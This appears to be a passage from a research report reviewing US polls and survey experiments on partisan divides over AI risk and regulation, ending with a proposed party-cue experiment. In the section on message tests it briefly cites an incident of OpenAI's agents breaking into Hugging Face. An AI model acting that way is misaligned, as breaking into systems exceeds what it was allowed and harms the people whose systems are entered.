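The margin of error on each gap is about 7 points, so the order is approximate, but it makes sense that the environment comes first. The parties were already deeply divided over it, and people can answer a question about AI and the environment without knowing anything about AI. The parties had no such division over medicine, and 57% of each expected AI to have a positive effect there when Annenberg asked in the spring.

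AP-NORC found a similar pattern in what people want the government to do. Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but differed more on the environment and on competition with other countries. The difference on competition fits the Politico poll that Goddard quoted, in which Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the country's lead.

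Gaps are also fairly large when a question mentions regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points. In the Massachusetts poll, majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation, but support was higher among Democrats (66%) than Republicans (54%). Eichen and colleagues concluded that the parties were "of one mind", partly because party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. This overstates their agreement, because ideology overlaps so much with party that controlling for it removes much of the partisan gap.

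The long fight over state AI laws seems to have had little effect on either party's voters. Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation, and 15% of each party chose the states. Many people weren't sure, including 37% of Republicans.

Some measures are so popular that most Republicans would support them even if the gap between the parties were wide. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found that 86% of adults wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. If Republicans make up 30% of adults, and the 14% who did not support the standards were all Republicans, the remaining 16 points, or 53% of Republicans, would still have supported them.

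*Trump and AI* (2026) reports a September 15 and 16 survey of 1,007 likely voters that shows how far the gap between parties can vary among the same respondents.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | −36 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of his job | 4% | 77% | −73 |

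The partisan gap on Trump's AI policy is five times as wide as the gap on safety, though most of that must reflect feelings about Trump himself. The AI policy gap is only half as wide as the gap on his job performance. Just 18% of Republicans disapproved of his AI policy, but 42% had no view of it, so many of his supporters had apparently not yet decided whether to back him on AI.

### The companies and their leaders

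Democrats have become less confident than Republicans that American companies will develop AI responsibly. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked this confidence. Two years earlier, the parties did not differ meaningfully.

Republicans and Democrats also diverged in their views of some AI companies. The Harris Poll asks Americans to rate well-known companies each year. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but Anthropic's was 1 point. The chief executive of The Harris Poll said that AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right".

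Trump's relations with the companies could explain this. He welcomed most of them, but his administration fought Anthropic over the military use of its models, so Republicans had reason to think better of the industry but not of Anthropic. Democrats might have liked Anthropic because of that fight. However, Harris measured opinions of companies, and people can judge a company by its products or prices without thinking about AI risk.

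It is less likely that many people took cues from the companies' leaders, because so few know who they are. In early October, three weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with him and 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). People may have heard the warnings without learning who gave them. That might have kept the warnings nonpartisan, but the warnings would then have lacked whatever authority Amodei has. AI leaders have limited authority in general, since 74% of people in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in them.

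### Which party people trust on AI

Polls from autumn 2026 differ on which party voters trust more on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 2 points, within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 13 points.

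| Poll | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 29 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September 24 to 28 | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Navigator Research, October 1 to 5 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The last column varies most, probably because the polls treated undecided people differently. Quinnipiac counted people as seeing no difference between the parties only if they volunteered that answer, and 13% did. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted. A poll that pushes people to choose will record weak preferences, which may reflect their general feelings about the parties more than their views on AI. Among people who chose a party, 49% to 59% chose the Democrats, so the polls disagree less than their headline results suggest.

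Trump's posts could also have reduced support for his party. He called the danger a hoax on September 14, so nearly all the interviews for the New York Times/Siena poll must have taken place beforehand, and Democrats led in all three later polls. On September 22, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also gave Democrats a significant advantage, though Rasmussen's polls tend to favor Republicans. But Democrats led by only 2 points in AP-NORC's poll, which is a tie, and results from different pollsters' questions can't show a trend.

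Far fewer people trust one party over the other on AI than on most issues. Navigator found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. Rothschild adds that Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30, a much bigger difference than any between the parties' overall figures.

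### Did opinion move after leaders spoke?

If leaders cause a partisan gap, it should be absent until they take sides and should change after they speak. But in Pew's polls, Republicans were already about 15 points more worried than Democrats in 2021, when hardly any party leader was talking about AI risk. A fairly large gap can therefore exist without party cues.

The idea that partisans follow their leaders fits the second half of the period better. Between summer 2023 and June 2025, President Biden issued his order on AI safety and Trump revoked it, while Republicans became less worried about AI and Democrats more worried. But two years leaves time for other causes. The change of president, for example, might have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats even if nobody in either party had mentioned AI.

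Annenberg's two surveys, conducted about four months apart, are a stricter test because 1,241 people answered both. Differences in who took part therefore can't explain much of the results.

| View | Democrats, spring and summer | Republicans, spring and summer | Gap, spring and summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the US | 45%, 41% | 38%, 36% | 7, 5 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77%, 80% | 53%, 58% | 24, 22 |
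| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57%, 69% | 39%, 54% | 18, 15 |

None of the gaps widened, though Trump issued a new AI order in June and his administration's dispute with Anthropic was already public. Opposition to data centers grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, even though Trump had sided with the industry. This was the largest shift in AI opinion that Annenberg measured. People in both parties may have been responding to higher electricity bills or to plans for data centers nearby.

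Trump's posts in September 2026 allow a sharper test because they have an exact date. *Trump and AI* surveyed voters over the next two days and still found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Only 42% of Republicans thought Trump cared more about innovation, while 28% thought he cared more about safety and the rest weren't sure. His position can't have moved many people who didn't know what it was, so the poll is better evidence that the cue had not yet reached many Republicans than that they rejected it.

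Republicans did come to view AI more favorably over the following weeks. In Navigator's September survey, 47% of them viewed it favorably and 48% unfavorably. By early October, 54% viewed it favorably and 39% unfavorably, so their net rating had risen from −1 to +15. This is the clearest sign in any of these polls that Republicans may have taken a cue from Trump's message.

Still, other explanations are plausible. Republicans' net rating had been +17 in December 2025, so it may have been recovering after a month of frightening headlines. The rating among all adults also rose, from −9 to +1. If Republicans were two-fifths of the sample, the rating among everyone else rose by about 6 points. If Navigator reached about 400 Republicans each time, the margin of error on their 16-point change is around 13 points. Few people seem to have been following Trump's AI policy closely, since 59% had heard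 little or nothing about his order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", which he signed at a recent AI summit.

Answers to other repeated questions changed little among the public as a whole. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Rasmussen found that 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, a change within the margin of error. The gap between the parties could still have grown, because opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans can cancel out in these totals.

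### Whether attentive people are more divided

On Zaller's account, a partisan gap that comes from leaders should be widest among people who follow the news. Nobody seems to have properly tested this for AI. Gottfried and colleagues' tables show opinion by party and by how much people had heard about AI, but not by the two together. Annenberg asked people how much they had heard, but its tables break opinion down only by party, AI use and age. Pew's 6-point gap over AI's effect on society could therefore be about 12 points among the half of adults who had heard a lot about AI and zero among the other half, which is roughly what Zaller's account predicts, or it could be 6 points in both halves.

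Pew's tables show that attention alone makes little difference to pessimism about AI. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 39% expected it to be bad for society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect good effects, 20% to 13%. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to have heard a lot, 53% to 45%, so a partisan gap among attentive people could also reflect who pays attention.

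News about AI now reaches most people, so how closely they follow the news may matter less. Navigator found that 83% of Americans were hearing news about AI. Among people who actively follow the news, 71% were hearing negative stories, compared with 60% of those who come across news only passively. The gap between the two groups may be larger for politicians' statements about AI, which carry party cues, than for AI news in general.

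### Wording, panels and sponsors

Small differences in wording can move AI polls by 10 points or more. The share of Americans who fear for humanity depends on what they have to agree to:

- 53% told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.
- 56% told the Massachusetts pollsters in April 2025 that AI would threaten humanity's future.
- 63% told Politico in September 2026 that there was a real possibility of AI destroying humanity.
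- 73% told Quinnipiac the same month that they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Dates explain some of the difference, but people also need less conviction to say they are "somewhat concerned" about what "could" happen than to call it likely. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Approval ratings are also hard to compare across polls. Trump's rating on AI was 31% in AP-NORC's poll and 33% in Navigator's, but 19% in *Trump and AI*, where 29% of voters were not sure.

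The choice of panel matters less than one might expect. Pew and AP-NORC recruit people at random, while YouGov (2026) draws its respondents from a panel that anyone can choose to join. A random sample is better in principle, but few of the people invited end up taking part. Pew multiplies the rates at which people answer its recruitment survey, agree to join its panel, stay active and complete a given survey:

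0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87 = 0.03

About 3% of the people Pew originally sampled are in its results. Weighting corrects for differences in traits such as age, education and party, but not for whatever makes someone willing to answer surveys for years. Opt-in panels don't seem to explain the large partisan gaps. YouGov's opt-in panel and AP-NORC's random one found gaps of similar size in September, and the opt-in Wisconsin survey found almost none.

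People's answers are not very stable either. Annenberg asked the same respondents about AI's effect on the country in spring and again in summer, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some had real reasons to change their minds within four months, but many probably had no firm opinion and put together an answer when asked, as Zaller would expect.

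Results by party also depend on how respondents are sorted into parties. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), an earlier report on the spring survey, 47% of Democrats expected AI to be bad for the country. The later report gives 45% for the same survey because it sorted people into parties differently. This 2-point difference is as large as any change in the first two gaps between spring and summer.

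In their summary, Eom and colleagues report that 84.2% of Republicans and 74.1% of Democrats thought AI would be at least somewhat beneficial for society, but the figures in their own table add up to 75.6% and 75.5%. The 10-point party gap in the summary is therefore an error.

Sponsors mostly influence which questions a pollster asks and which answers it publicizes. Navigator advises progressives on messaging, and *Trump and AI* names no sponsor. The finding in *Trump and AI* that Republicans put safety first would be useful to anyone campaigning for regulation. That is no reason to dismiss the result, but safety is easy to support, and the poll didn't specify what people would have to give up for it.

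### Polls outside the United States

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Those countries could still have wide gaps between parties, even where average concern is low. The survey that found Green voters in Germany especially favorable to AI moderation suggests that views differ by party there too, but it covers only one date, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

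### How much voters care

Before the midterms, people in both parties distrusted large technology companies, according to a survey reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026). *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters also wanted new regulations. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI.

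In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last among the reasons people gave for their votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). When asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, the same voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Opponents of data centers also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. People can evidently have a clear preference about AI and act on it when they can vote on it directly, but choose their representatives for other reasons.

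Most voters do not yet care much about AI, so the current partisan gaps matter less in elections. They are also easier to change, because party cues sway people more on issues they care less about. If many people lose their jobs to AI, or it becomes a main theme of the 2028 presidential campaign, voters may care much more about it, and the positions that party leaders take before then could matter most.

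## Experiments on messages and messengers about AI

Republicans warmed to AI in the weeks after President Trump called its dangers a hoax. They may have been following him or recovering from a month of alarming headlines, and an experiment can separate these explanations. In experiments on AI, people have changed their answers after reading a page or less about it, often more after bad news than good. But nobody seems to have tested how people respond to learning where party leaders stand on catastrophic AI risk.

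### A politician without a party

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why political parties had said so little about AI. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people, 3,979 of them in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. Each person read one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician, except for a control group of 3,304 who read none.

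The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before continuing, so they probably paid more attention than they would to a politician on the news.

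In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The table shows, in percentage points, how each statement changed that share and the share who gave job losses as a reason.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |

The balanced statement had the same effect as the pessimistic one, but weaker, so people who heard good and bad predictions together seem to have given more weight to the bad ones.

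The statements mostly influenced people who initially held the opposite view. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the other two raised concern about jobs mainly among people who had been optimistic. This may partly be because people who are already worried about jobs have less room to become more worried. But it also fits Zaller's account, in which people reject a message only if they can tell that it comes from the wrong side, since these statements contained no sign of which side they came from.

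Respondents could then say whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. The first column of the next table shows the control group's answers. The other two columns are rough calculations from the effects Battiston and colleagues report.

| Would sign | No statement | After the optimistic statement | After the balanced statement |
|---|---|---|---|
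| Optimistic petition | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| Balanced petition | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Pessimistic petition | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| Any petition | 45% | 42% | 42% |

Battiston and colleagues define polarization as how common the optimistic and pessimistic petitions are relative to the balanced one. Among people willing to sign something, the balanced petition's share rose from about 36% to 39% after the optimistic statement and to 42% after the balanced one. They conclude that politicizing AI reduces both polarization and people's willingness to act. This could explain why parties had left AI alone, since they look for issues that rally supporters against opponents.

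The paper's conclusion is broader than its results support. The balanced petition gained only about one point in absolute terms, so its share rose mostly because fewer people chose the other two. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on any petition, and warnings are the messages about AI that people now hear most. Only around 3% of respondents actually signed on the website, where the researchers could not link signatures to the statements people had read. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 respondents about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views.

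The most important limit is that the politician was fictitious and had no party, so the experiment tested political arguments without a party cue for respondents to follow or reject. Its measure of polarization also differs from the partisan gap. If some Democrats stopped signing the optimistic petition and some Republicans stopped signing the pessimistic one, both petitions would lose signatures. That would count as less polarization by this measure, even though the parties had moved further apart.

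### Articles about benefits and harms

Another experiment, in May 2024, tested longer messages with 3,165 Americans. Some read a mock news article of a little over 400 words, which described either how AI could improve health care, work, public safety and education or how it could harm them. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then rated AI's future effects from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 and the negative one lowered it by 0.80.

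The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 on a 7-point scale, while the positive article did not reduce it. People who are hopeful about AI apparently still see a need for rules. Readers of the negative article also became less confident that science solves more problems than it creates.

These effects may be somewhat inflated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the two article groups with 829 and 877. If the groups were meant to be equal in size, the researchers removed about a third of the people assigned an article, and those who remained were probably more attentive.

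Shorter messages have had less effect. In an earlier experiment, 58% of Americans who read no argument supported developing AI. Support was 59% among those who read a sentence about AI's promise and 55% among those who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Few experiments have mentioned extinction, and this one did so only briefly, alongside other dangers.

A 2023 field experiment suggests that reading about AI can affect people's views for at least a few days. Researchers hired American online workers to classify expert comments about AI, and 1,502 completed the final survey. Workers who read mostly positive comments were still slightly more favorable to the use of AI in government decisions four to seven days later. For some workers, an algorithm rather than a manager decided who got the better-paid task. These workers put less effort into the work, but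 their views on AI in government did not change, even if the algorithm had rejected them. Reading about AI seems to have affected workers' policy views more than their own experience with it did.

*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (University of Zurich, 2025) describes experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence that talk of extinction does not distract readers from those harms. It could still distract lawmakers and journalists, who don't have time to address everything that worries them.

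People who are new to the subject may be the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the Harvard event. Of those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and nobody raised them. But the survey had no comparison group, and the event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of catastrophe.

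### Scientists, journalists and chatbots

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the message about AI and its source. They told 2,142 Americans either that AI saves energy or that it uses a lot of it, and attributed the message to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing. The table shows effects on scales from −100 to 100.

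| View | Effect of the positive message | Effect of the negative message |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| AI companies need stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| The government should subsidize AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative message changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The positive message, however, changed support for subsidies more than the negative one did, probably because it described the same kind of technology the government would subsidize.

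In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the messenger made almost no difference. The negative message lowered beliefs about AI and the environment by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes measured, whether people would prefer a fridge with AI, and that could easily be due to chance. The two messengers were also similar, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. Neither was linked to a party, so the result doesn't suggest that people would treat Trump and a scientist alike.

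Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, more directly examined how elites affect opinion. They analyzed American news coverage of AI and the cues elites were giving the public, then ran an experiment within a representative US survey. They randomly varied the content and source of a message and measured support for policies to regulate AI. The messages covered the three themes they had identified in the news: racial bias in decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of language models. Any effects of these messages would be weak evidence of how people respond to messages about loss of control or extinction, which party leaders had barely discussed at the time.

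Partisans' support for AI in government could also depend on who would otherwise make the decisions. *Ad Machina* describes a survey experiment from summer 2024 with about 2,500 Americans, designed to test whether people prefer to leave government decisions to AI when the other party holds power. If they do, Democrats and Republicans might switch positions on AI in government whenever the presidency passed from one party to the other, even if no one gave them a cue about AI.

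An experiment with a chatbot shows more directly how partisan suspicion can affect persuasion. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters hope. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version added information about the politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Trump for Democratic participants, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

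On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, which read no warning, and by 0.86 points among people who read the stronger one. The warning therefore reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%

with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%, so the photograph and the details about Altman added little, if anything. Democrats and Republicans reacted in much the same way.

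People who read the stronger warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more, and neither warning made people tune out. Almost three-quarters of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained even after the stronger warning. People might also engage and argue more when a company leader whom they associate with the other party warns about AI, but this is a guess because DiGiuseppe and Robison tested economic topics and a chatbot's credibility.

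### Message tests by interested groups

Groups that want to influence AI policy also test messages. Their results are weaker evidence, because sponsors choose what to test and many of the tests have no control group. But the tests sometimes cover people and subjects that academic researchers have not studied.

In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had publicly warned against blocking state AI laws. They showed voters unattributed statements by five prominent people.

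| Speaker, hidden from voters | Gist of the statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Sen. Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and enriches an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | The country must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
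| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | AI may be our best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The pope's statement did best, but it was also the easiest to accept. It is hard to object to moral discernment, while agreeing with Andreessen's statement meant accepting that AI might be better than electricity. Because the speakers were anonymous, the test measured the appeal of their words, not their authority. Showing the names to a randomly chosen half of the voters would have shown whether Republicans agree more with Hawley's statement when they know it is his, and whether Democrats agree less.

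Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment with real party labels. Each voter heard about a Democratic or Republican House candidate who held one of three positions on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump's and Harris's voters both preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican candidates who wanted to block state AI laws lost support even among Trump's voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but gained support among Republican voters in Democratic states.

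This seems to be the closest anyone has come to a party-cue experiment on AI, but it measures how a candidate's position on AI changes voters' views of the candidate, rather than their views of AI, which a cue experiment would measure. It also relies on people's own reports of how their votes would shift, which Toscano and Stone advise treating with caution.

In a December poll, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill to block state AI laws. About 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the bill. Some of them may have been reacting to Trump's name, but the poll can't be used to test this because no comparable group of Democrats answered the same question without it.

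The choice of words can also determine which party looks more worried. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which generally supports AI safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. The next table shows responses by party to four of those questions and one on export controls.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
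|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards led by government, not companies | 67% | 61% | 6 |
| Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Formal review before release | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| National security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 61% | 72% | −11 |

With about 340 people from each party, the margin of error on a gap is roughly 8 points, so only the last two gaps are clearly larger than chance would produce. The questions differ in policy as well as wording, so they can't isolate the effect of framing. Still, a leader who presented AI testing as a matter of national security would probably win over some Republicans and lose some Democrats.

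Poll answers also depend on the alternative a question offers. In the same poll, 57% would ban a local data center if the only alternative was one with no AI rules, compared with 38% if the alternative came with safeguards. Opponents and developers of data centers could each quote the figure that suits them.

Message testers have also compared warnings from company leaders with a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which people turned a dial to rate a message as they heard it. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script instead used the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard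 of, and was much more persuasive.

If this result holds, company leaders' warnings could widen the partisan gap even though they carry no party label, while news of an actual incident might not. The evidence is thin, though, because Engagious names no client, gives no sample size, and did not randomly assign participants to scripts. The August script also differed in other ways, including an open acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction. A more robust finding may be that participants in July supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were also more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general.

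Party strategists use message tests to win votes. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people about AI in March. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the survey's real purpose was to find the AI rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats", citing the survey's own last slide. ITIF is a technology think tank that tends to oppose new regulation, so it has a stake in the matter, but the objection is fair. Each side can also quote the survey's results, since 57% thought AI was moving too fast, but slightly more people were optimistic about its future than pessimistic (44% to 41%).

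Such tests may matter more for how they influence politicians than for what they reveal about the public. If Democratic candidates adopt the lines that test best, voters will hear those lines mainly from Democrats and will come to associate a previously nonpartisan argument with the party.

### The experiment that nobody has run

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that randomizes what people learn about real party leaders' positions on catastrophic AI risk. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Every respondent would read the same short, neutral account of the dispute, followed by one sentence that differed between groups. The shared account would explain that some researchers and company leaders fear AI could escape human control and kill a great many people, while others think this is far-fetched.

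| Group | What it reads about leaders | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Opinion without a cue |
| 2 | Trump called the danger a hoax | A cue against worrying, from a Republican |
| 3 | Trump's administration already tests some advanced AI | Whether Republicans also follow Trump the other way |
| 4 | Joe Biden, as president, signed an order on AI safety | A cue in favor of action, from a Democrat |
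| 5 | The sentences about Trump's "hoax" and Biden's order | Open conflict between the parties |
| 6 | Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program together | Agreement across parties |

All of these sentences are true. This matters because respondents may not believe an invented position, and researchers should avoid misleading them about a current issue. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, used a similar overlap in an experiment with 5,566 people. The Environmental Protection Agency had endorsed the same use of antibiotics under both Trump and Biden, so the researchers could truthfully associate the policy with either administration.

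The experiment should measure beliefs about risk and support for policy separately, for instance by asking how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether the government should require safety tests. If Trump's position changed only Republicans' answers to the second question, he would be shaping what they want done about AI but not how dangerous they think it is.

The sample would have to be large, because the effect of interest is a change in the partisan gap, which combines the sampling error of four groups of people (Democrats and Republicans, with and without the cue). If each contains n people, and about half of them hold the view in question, the standard error of the change is

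√(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1 / √n

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

n = (2.8 / change in gap)²

| Change in gap to detect | People per party in each group | Total, groups 1 and 5 only | Total, all six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 400 | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 | 9,408 |
| 5 points | 3,136 | 12,544 | 37,632 |

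A five-point change in the partisan gap is a sensible target for an experiment to detect. The statements that Battiston and colleagues used changed demand for intervention by 2.6 to 6.7 points, and a party cue that moved Republicans down by 3 points and Democrats up by 2 would widen the gap by 5. Their experiment was too small to detect a change that small. In the American part, about 1,000 people received each statement, perhaps 400 from each party, so it could reliably detect only a change of around 14 points or more in the gap. They found no significant differences by political ideology, but they could easily have missed a moderate difference between Democrats and Republicans.

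Researchers could save money by also asking participants for their opinions a week or two before the experiment. Earlier answers explain part of the variation in later ones, which multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two. With the correlation of 0.64 from the Annenberg surveys, the factor is 0.59, and detecting a 5-point change takes about 7,400 respondents for two groups or 22,200 for all six. The two-group version is feasible, since Battiston and colleagues surveyed more people than that.

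The first survey should also ask people what they think Trump's position is, because reading it again may not affect those who already know it. Most Republicans did not know it just after his posts, so many could still be unaware of it.

Experiments could also measure how much people care about AI. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, the follow-up to Barber and Pope's research, found that Republicans who cared about an issue were more resistant to Trump when he took a liberal position, but followed him even more readily when he took a conservative one. Republicans who care about AI might therefore accept the word "hoax" and disregard the news that his administration tests AI models.

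A final survey should check whether any effect lasts. Researchers would have to work hard to keep people in the study. If only a quarter of participants returned, roughly the proportion in the follow-up by Battiston and colleagues, the smallest change the survey could reliably detect would double from 5 points to 10.

If the partisan gap widened when people read about Trump and Biden's opposing positions, but not when they read about Hawley and Blumenthal's joint proposal, that would be strong evidence that conflict between party leaders can divide the public over AI risk. It would not show how much of the existing gap came from leaders, because reading one sentence in a survey is very different from hearing a president repeat his position for months.

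## Explanations of the partisan gap other than cues from leaders

Democrats and Republicans might have come to disagree about AI even if no politician had mentioned it. They trust different governments, hold different beliefs about markets, tend to do different jobs and worry about different problems. Any of these differences could produce a partisan gap, but it would appear on different questions and at different times than a gap produced by cues from leaders.

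### Who is in power

In 2024, under President Biden, Republicans were more skeptical than Democrats that the government could regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, Democrats were more skeptical, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 and 2026 | Republicans, 2024 and 2026 | Gap, 2024 and 2026 |
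|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54%, 74% | 70%, 61% | −16, 13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59%, 65% | 60%, 53% | −1, 12 |

The gap on government moved by

(74 − 54) − (61 − 70) = 29 points

which is about twice the change in the gap on worry between 2023 and 2025. It also ended up slightly smaller than it began, so the parties swapped sides without polarizing.

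A general dislike of regulation can't explain the partisan gap, because people's trust apparently depends on who would do the regulating. In March 2025, two months after Trump's return to office, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. In most of the 25 countries in another survey, Pew Research Center found that supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI.

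In the best experiment on this, conducted in spring 2024, Burnitt and colleagues told American Democrats about the spraying of citrus crops with streptomycin, an antibiotic that doctors also use. Most participants then read the Environmental Protection Agency's scientific case that the spraying was safe. These participants all read the same evidence, but half learned that the agency had made its case under Trump and half that it had done so under Biden.

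With Biden's name attached, 28.6% wanted the spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1% with Trump's. Democrats in the Trump group also trusted the agency's evaluation less and gave 39 cents of a $1 bonus to an organization that opposes the spraying, compared with 34 cents in the Biden group. But a few days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, the two groups valued a gift card for orange juice about equally. People may likewise distrust the other party's AI rules but keep using chatbots.

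The experiment can't fully separate distrust of a government from an out-party cue, because participants read that Trump's administration supported the decision. The control group saw neither side's arguments, so it can't show whether Trump's name put Democrats off or Biden's won them over. All 5,566 participants were Democrats because the researchers could not recruit enough Republicans. The two influences are also hard to separate in ordinary life. Burnitt and colleagues searched 15 years of cable news transcripts and found that 37% of segments about a federal agency's regulations also named a presidential administration.

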